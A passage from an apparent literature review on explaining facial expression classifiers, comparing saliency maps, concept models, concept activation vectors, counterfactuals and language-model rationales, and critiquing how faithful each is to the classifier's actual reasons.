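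The experiment measured how well a picture conveys an expression, not how well people understand the network. Participants named the expression they saw, and the researchers compared their answers with the network's labels. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this task from predicting what the AI would answer, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether sketches help people find the AI's errors.

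Sketches could even make errors harder to find. If the network labels a grimace "happy", the second term in the formula pulls the drawing towards a happy face. The program drops this term for the last 30% of the steps, but the earlier steps may already have shaped the drawing. A viewer would then quickly recognise happiness and agree with the wrong label. The results don't separate correct labels from wrong ones, so they can't show how often this happens.

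Before the timed experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 19 students to think aloud while they interpreted the pictures without a time limit. One student noticed lines in a face only after seeing them in the sketch. Another, looking at a masked photograph, said, "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted by the AI". This participant used the map to confirm a judgement about the face, which is a different task from working out what the AI had learned.

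John and colleagues also used recognition to evaluate maps, but they hid the highlighted areas instead of displaying them. They tested four kinds of map by asking 154 people whether the partly covered faces were happy or sad. People made more mistakes when the researchers' own maps determined which areas were hidden than when Grad-CAM or two related methods did. This suggests that the researchers' maps marked areas that people need to recognise the expression. It doesn't show that the network needs the same areas, and a map that covers more of the face would have an advantage in such a test.

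### What each study measured

The studies used words such as "understanding" and "interpretable" for different outcomes. Only one tested whether people could predict a classifier's labels, including its mistakes.

| Study | Explanations | Outcome measured | The model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahulanthran and colleagues, 2025 | LIME, SHAP, gradient maps, action units | Prediction, appropriate trust, ratings | Half of the test faces |
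| Nahulanthran and colleagues, 2024 | Video, action units in words, landmarks | Control of the system, game performance, trust | Affected the game, but not tested separately |
| ter Burg and Kaya | Grad-CAM, SHAP for facial measurements | Impressions | No statements about them |
| Heimerl and colleagues | LIME, confidence values | Impressions, descriptions of the network | Included, with the labels visible |
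| Zhang and colleagues | Saliency maps, outlines, sketches | Recognition of expressions in brief displays | Not analysed separately |
| John and colleagues | Four kinds of saliency map | Recognition with important areas hidden | Not relevant to the task |

These differences explain some of the apparent disagreements. LIME helped people notice a highlighted background in the NOVA study but did not significantly improve predictions in the 2025 experiment. These results are compatible because seeing that a patch lies outside the face is much easier than predicting which wrong label it will lead to. Self-reported trust rose in the navigation game but not in the 2025 experiment or the NOVA study, perhaps because only the game gave people something to gain from controlling the system.

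A more decisive experiment would compare ordinary heatmaps, action units described in words, and no explanation, with about 175 people in each group. Participants would see the explanations only while learning about the classifier, then predict its labels for new faces, half of which it had misclassified. The researchers would report results separately for the correctly classified and misclassified faces. They would also take the action units from the classifier's own calculation, as the navigation game did, so that participants could not score better because a second network had supplied the answer.

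## Explanations in words, concepts and counterfactuals

The lip corner puller (action unit 12) and the lip corner depressor (action unit 15) move the same part of the mouth in opposite directions, so a heatmap can look the same for a smile and a sad face. *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) uses this pair to argue that an explanation should name the movement as well as mark its location. Other researchers look for the change that would have produced a different label, or have a language model write out its reasons. These formats give a viewer more information than a heatmap does, but they can also be wrong in more ways.

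### Models that name the movements first

Li and Mahmoud's Attention-Guided Concept Model (AGCM) first estimates which concepts are present in a face and then computes the emotion from them. Concepts are properties that people can name, in this case action units, gaze direction and head pose. The calculation has four steps:

1. A transformer divides the face into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
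2. For each concept, AGCM computes an attention map over the patches. From the highlighted patches it produces two more lists, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent.
3. It estimates the probability p that the concept is present, then weights the first list by p and the second by 1 − p.
4. A single layer turns the weighted lists of all the concepts into class scores.

Training penalises the model for wrong emotion labels, wrong concept probabilities, and attention maps that miss the region where facial landmarks place the concept. For datasets without action-unit labels, Li and Mahmoud used OpenFace to label 18 action units.

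AGCM reached 94.4% accuracy on RAF-DB and 65.6% on AffectNet with eight labels. S2D, the best opaque model in the comparison on RAF-DB, reached 92.6% and 63.8%, so naming concepts did not reduce accuracy. But a small network that received only hand-designed measurements, such as action units, reached 67.0% and 37.1%.

The 27-point gap on RAF-DB raises the question of what AGCM uses besides action units. Part of the gap may come from OpenFace's errors, which AGCM could partly average out during training. Another likely source is the list of numbers for each concept, which can hold far more information than a probability. The list for "lip corner puller" could also record visible teeth, lipstick or skin texture, and the last layer could use any of it, a problem known as concept leakage. The explanation "lip corner puller, 99%" could then be true of the face even though the label depended on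 the lipstick. To measure the leakage, one could give each concept two fixed lists, so that only the probabilities differ from face to face, and retrain the last layer. The drop in accuracy would show how much the other information had contributed.

Li and Mahmoud covered the upper or lower half of the face in some video frames to see how the concept scores changed. In all six examples they print, the probability of a movement in the covered half fell, in one case from 99.5% to 20% for the brow lowerer. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the face. But in all six, the probability of a movement in the visible half rose, once from 69% to 86%, although nothing in that half had changed. Each score therefore depends on more than the region its attention map is trained to mark.

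AGCM also presents a concept's probability as its contribution to the label, but these are different quantities. The upper lip raiser is among the four most probable concepts in five of six example faces, which range from happy to afraid, so its presence explains little about why the faces got different labels. If the last layer gave that concept a weight of zero, it would contribute nothing even at a probability of 99%. Because the last layer is linear, Li and Mahmoud could have calculated the real contributions by multiplying each concept's probability by its weight.

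### Concept activation vectors

A concept model has to be trained as one from the start. For existing networks, Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors, in the same paper as their experiment with captioned pictures. To test whether an expression classifier is sensitive to visible teeth, a researcher collects pictures that show teeth and a set of random pictures, and records the values each picture produces in one layer of the network. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the pictures with teeth. *FastCAV* (2025) notes that if the linear classifier can't separate the sets well, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer.

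The next step is to ask whether moving in that direction raises a class score. If g is the gradient of the score for "happy" with respect to the layer's values, the sensitivity is

D = g · v

For a layer with only two values, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and g might be (1, −0.5). Then D = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so slightly more "teeth" would raise the "happy" score. The TCAV score is the share of faces in a class for which D is positive. If D is positive for 80 of 100 happy faces, the TCAV score is 0.8. Unlike a single heatmap, this score describes a whole class. But a D of 0.001 counts the same as a D of 10, and because D is based on a gradient, it describes only the effect of small changes.

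*Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (Asokan, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a network that combines video, sound and words. It is the only study of concepts among the post-hoc papers that Johnson and colleagues reviewed. The network classified acted conversations from the IEMOCAP collection into six emotions with 57.5% accuracy, or 41.7% from video alone. The three concepts were high voice pitch, the positive or negative sentiment of the words, and a face that differs from its neutral state.

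The researchers defined the pitch concept by a measurable threshold of 250 hertz. In the layer that handles sound alone, the concept scored highest for anger (0.865) and frustration (0.726), as people would expect of a raised voice. In the layer that combines all the signals, it unexpectedly scored 1 for sadness and 0.988 for neutral speech. The score for neutral speech was also not significantly different from the scores of vectors trained on randomly labelled examples. A TCAV score close to 1 can therefore be meaningless, and researchers need the comparison with random vectors to check whether it is.

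The facial concept has a more basic flaw. Asokan and colleagues built it from 2,200 examples labelled happy, excited or frustrated and 2,200 labelled neutral, without measuring how far each face departed from neutral. The resulting vector points from one set of emotion labels to another. The network was trained to tell those labels apart, so it is hardly surprising that the concept scored highest for happy and excited in the video layer. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that the examples only approximate the concept, but still conclude that the network uses concepts that people understand, "just like humans". A better set of examples would show raised lip corners under many labels, including polite smiles that annotators had called neutral.

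*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector also varies with the random pictures and with chance in training the linear classifier. Asokan and colleagues allowed for this by training 30 vectors per concept. Instead of training a classifier, *ConEx* (2026) takes the average of the layer's values for examples of the concept and subtracts the average for examples of other concepts. It finds the concepts automatically and draws a saliency map from them, so the viewer gets both a location and a concept. Someone still has to decide what to call each concept, and "smile" and "teeth" may fit the same examples.

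### The smallest change that gives another label

A counterfactual explanation answers a question that the impossibility theorem puts beyond the reach of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, namely what would happen if the face were different. In the invented scores for the party photograph, happiness had 4 points and surprise had 2, and fully widening the woman's narrowed eyes added 3 points to surprise. If t is how far the eyes have opened, from 0 to 1, and the score rises steadily, the label changes when

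2 + 3t > 4

or once her eyes are more than two-thirds of the way to fully wide. A viewer who knows this can predict the label for a range of similar faces.

Del Castillo Torres and colleagues tried to get explanations of this kind from the contrastive explanation method (CEM) and compared them with LIME. CEM searches for a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the picture that is enough for the label, and a pertinent negative, the smallest addition that would change the label. Both are easy to read on handwritten digits. For a 4, the pertinent positive is its three strokes, and the pertinent negative is a line across the top, which would make it a 9.

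On the computer-drawn faces, the pertinent negatives changed the predicted emotion from surprise to fear, from anger to sadness and from sadness to fear. They gave some idea of which areas mattered, but the researchers found them much less clear than LIME's patches. The pertinent positives were mostly isolated pixels that explained nothing to a person. The researchers recommend LIME for pictures with so many features. Their comparison covers three faces and no users, and it favours LIME because LIME had divided each face into 50 connected patches, while CEM could alter single pixels.

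The search returns scattered dots because of how it measures the size of a change. Suppose it adds up the changes in brightness across all pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the eyebrows might alter 1,000 pixels by 0.3 each, a total of 300, while altering 60 scattered pixels by 0.5 each totals only 30. If both change the label, the search returns the dots because their total is smaller. The dots do show a change that would alter the network's label, and may even reveal that the network is fragile, but no facial movement could produce them.

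Counting action units instead of pixels would make the raised eyebrows a single change. The search then needs an image generator that can raise eyebrows without altering anything else, like the one Büchner and colleagues used to vary symmetry. Someone also has to decide how to compare movements, such as whether slightly widened eyes are a smaller change than a fully dropped jaw. But the result is easy to verify by running the network on the changed face and checking whether the label changes.

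### From a heatmap to a sentence

*XFERa*, by Macchiarulo, De Carolis and colleagues, keeps the heatmap and adds a written explanation for people without technical knowledge. The classifier is a convolutional network with an accuracy of about 87% on RAF-DB. Once it has chosen a label, the software takes these steps:

1. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for the label, and the software aligns it with 68 facial landmarks.
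2. Landmarks where the heatmap exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation count as "hot".
3. The software looks up the action units typical of the predicted emotion and keeps those with enough hot landmarks, 70% in the published algorithm.
4. It checks that OpenFace has detected each remaining unit, and combines OpenFace's score with the heatmap's.
5. GPT-4 receives the label and descriptions of the units that passed, and writes a short explanation.

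The text has the same main gap as the map, because the heatmap still supplies only a location. In the table that links action units to landmarks, the lip corner puller, which belongs to happiness, and the lip tightener, which belongs to anger, have the same 20 landmarks around the mouth. A highlighted mouth therefore supports "lip corners raised" if the label is "happy" and "lips tightened" if it is "angry". OpenFace does check that the movement is there, which makes the sentence more likely to be true of the face. But it has no access to the classifier, so it can't show that the movement influenced the label.

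Step 3 also limits the explanation to facial movements listed for the predicted emotion. If the classifier mistakes a grimace for happiness, the software considers only the cheek raiser and the lip corner puller, so the explanation can never mention a lowered brow. It can't mention the background either, because the background has no landmarks. A heatmap that highlighted a wall would at least have looked odd, but the sentence omits the wall. DEFAULTS did not restrict its descriptions to a list for the chosen emotion.

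The prompt for GPT-4 then includes an instruction to explain "why the emotion occurred". This wording encourages an account of the person's feelings, although the system has information, at most, about why the classifier assigned a label.

Macchiarulo and colleagues showed heatmaps and written explanations to 22 people aged 20 to 80 and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much these increased their confidence in the system's decisions. The highest rating came from 77% of them. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and it did not ask participants to predict a label or spot an error. It is also unclear whether more confidence is a good result, since the classifier was right on only 66% of 490 posed pictures from a collection outside its training data.

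### Language models that give their reasons

Given a picture, a multimodal language model can write its reasons before it names an emotion. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAG* that such reasons are often fluent but have little connection to the face. They therefore train a model to support its reasoning with boxes around the places where action units are active.

They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and built a training set of about 318,000 faces from AffectNet, FERPlus and RAF-DB. An action-unit detector marked the active units in each face. A larger Qwen model then received the picture and the detected units and wrote an explanation ending in a label. If the label was wrong, the software removed it from the options and had the model write a new explanation, repeating this until the model reached the correct label or ran out of options.

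Lin and colleagues say this procedure leads to more faithful explanations than giving the model the answer would. But after several wrong attempts, few labels are left, and the model writes a justification for whichever one remains. The resulting training set therefore includes the kind of justification that the method is meant to prevent.

The smaller model first learned to imitate these explanations. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers for each face, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward was the sum of three scores, for the correct label, the correct format and the boxes. To score the boxes, the software computed each box's overlap (intersection over union) with the nearest active action unit and averaged the highest overlaps. If a model draws three boxes with overlaps of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and the detector found two active units, the box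 reward is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6.

| Training on RAF-DB | Accuracy | Overlap of boxes with active units |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.8% | |
| Imitating explanations | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| Rewards for label and format added | 90.2% | 43.5% |
| Reward for boxes added | 92.8% | 60.2% |

The final models, tuned separately for each collection, also reached 91.5% on FERPlus and 67.0% on AffectNet. The third row is the most informative about faithfulness, because rewarding correct labels raised accuracy while the boxes got slightly worse. The model therefore did not need better boxes to give better labels. The boxes still seem useful in training, since removing them from the explanations the model imitated lowered accuracy by about two points.

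The reward for boxes measures agreement with a detector, and any active unit counts. A box around a lowered brow therefore earns full credit even when the sentence it accompanies is about raised lip corners. The model writes the boxes as numbers in its text, and it has access to the whole face whatever boxes it writes. Covering the boxed areas and checking whether the label changes would show whether the model depends on them.

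Five raters, two of them experts in facial expressions, compared explanations from TAG after the first stage with those of the original model. They preferred TAG's in 66% of cases and the original's in 13%, with the rest tied. They were asked to consider the correctness of the label as well as whether the reasoning was plausible and grounded in the face. TAG's labels were right far more often, which could account for much of the preference.

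### Whether the reasons match the cause

A written explanation can fail by describing something that isn't in the picture. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, split models' explanations of emotional videos into single claims and checked each against the recording. Among the 17 models with access to the video, the share of unsupported claims about facial expressions ranged from 3.8% for a version of Qwen3-VL to 40.7% for Emotion-LLaMA. Emotion-LLaMA and AffectGPT, which had a rate of 37.7%, were both built for emotions, so specialised training doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. Even when a model describes a raised brow correctly, it may have based its label on something else.

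An experiment inside vision-language models shows how easily the description can follow the emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed one vector per emotion. They averaged a model's internal values over many faces with the same emotion label, subtracted the average over all six emotions, and cleaned the result further. They then added a vector to the model's values while it processed a different face. On AffectNet, this raised the log-probability of the added emotion by an average of 4.96 in one model, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. On RAF-DB, it changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the pictures and the predicted gender for only 2%.

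When the researchers added the vector for anger, the model's descriptions also changed to include visual cues that fitted anger, although the photograph was the same. A reader who saw only the text would look for the cause in the face rather than in the added vector. The text was arguably still faithful, because the intervention had changed how the model represented the face and the text reflected that representation. Xing and colleagues illustrate these changes in the descriptions with excerpts but don't count how often they happen.

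*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the link between reasons and labels directly. Its system, FACR, represents the face as one number between 0 and 1 for each action unit, and computes the label from those numbers. Setting a number to zero removes that unit from the calculation. Training requires a label's score to change when a unit that should matter is removed, and to stay the same when an irrelevant one is.

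For pain, an established formula defines which units should matter:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

It adds the lowered brow, the stronger of two movements around the eyes, the stronger of two around the nose and upper lip, and closed eyes. The special training raised the agreement between this list and the units that drove the system's pain score from hardly any (0.08) to 0.57. It also slightly reduced the system's ability to detect pain, from 0.83 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

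FACR also controls the text when a language model writes the explanation. It lowers the score of an action unit's word if the unit's value is below 0.5, and lowers it more the further the value falls. Removing a unit from the calculation therefore removes it from the explanation. Huynh and colleagues found that explanations written without this control were unfaithful. They also note that TAG and similar systems have been judged by accuracy or plausibility, not by tests of faithfulness.

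Huynh and colleagues state that their measure shows whether the system follows the list it was given, not whether it discovered the list. The system would follow a wrong list too. On a task with seven emotion labels, agreement with the units that were actually active stayed at 0.24 when they estimated the list from data, no better than without the special training. It reached 0.59 when they used a list from the psychological literature.

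The test also begins after the system has turned the face into numbers. Suppose the number for "brow lowerer" responds to wrinkles on an older person's forehead. The explanation will then include a lowered brow. Setting the number to zero will change both the label and the text, so the system will pass. Detecting this error requires changing the photograph, for instance by smoothing the wrinkles.

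### Rewarding a model for its heatmap

Researchers have also begun using saliency maps to train language models. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes a map that traces how information from the picture reaches the answer through the words of the model's reasoning. The reward is the share of the map's total that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant part of the picture, the same ratio Finzel and colleagues used to evaluate maps of action units. The training set had 8,080 general questions about pictures, such as what a book is about based on its cover, and no emotion tasks.

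After training, the share inside the box rose from 19% to 30%, and the brightest point lay inside it in 39% of cases, up from 24%. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher than after the same training without the map reward. Rewarding only the map, not the correct answer, came within 0.6 points of the full method. This is reasonable evidence that training a model's map to highlight the right region can improve its answers.

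Gong and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, in which their maps matched or outperformed those of most other methods. They used a standard model, so the tests don't show whether the maps remain faithful once a model has been rewarded for how its maps look. An expression classifier trained this way, with boxes around action units, would have the same weakness as the networks that Belharbi and colleagues trained to match action-unit maps.

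### The formats side by side

| Format | Where | What | Direction of the effect | What would change the label | How to test faithfulness | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | No | If signed, relative to a baseline | No | Scramble the network, delete or edit regions | Many studies, mixed results |
| Concept model (AGCM) | Yes | Yes | Not in the published displays | Only if one changes the concepts and reruns the last layer | Change one concept, remove leaked information | None for AGCM |
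| Concept activation vector | No | Yes | Yes, for small changes | No | Compare with random vectors, edit the concept in the picture | Helped with dog breeds when combined with a warning |
| Contrastive explanation (CEM) | Yes, often as scattered pixels | No | Towards a named alternative | Yes | Run the network on the changed picture | None for the avatar faces |
| Map plus text (XFERa) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Remove the named movement from the face | Confidence ratings from 22 people |
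| Language-model rationale (TAG) | Yes, as boxes | Yes | Stated in words | Not usually | Edit the face or the rationale and rerun | Preferences of five raters |

The same test would work for every explanation format that names a facial movement. A researcher could take 100 faces that a classifier has mislabelled, use an image editor to remove the movement that each explanation names, and count how many labels change. The researcher would then repeat the test on the original faces, removing an equally visible movement that the explanation doesn't name. If removing the named movements changes 60 labels and removing the others changes 15, the explanations identify something the classifier depends on. If the numbers are about equal, the explanations don't explain the labels, though they may still describe the faces correctly.
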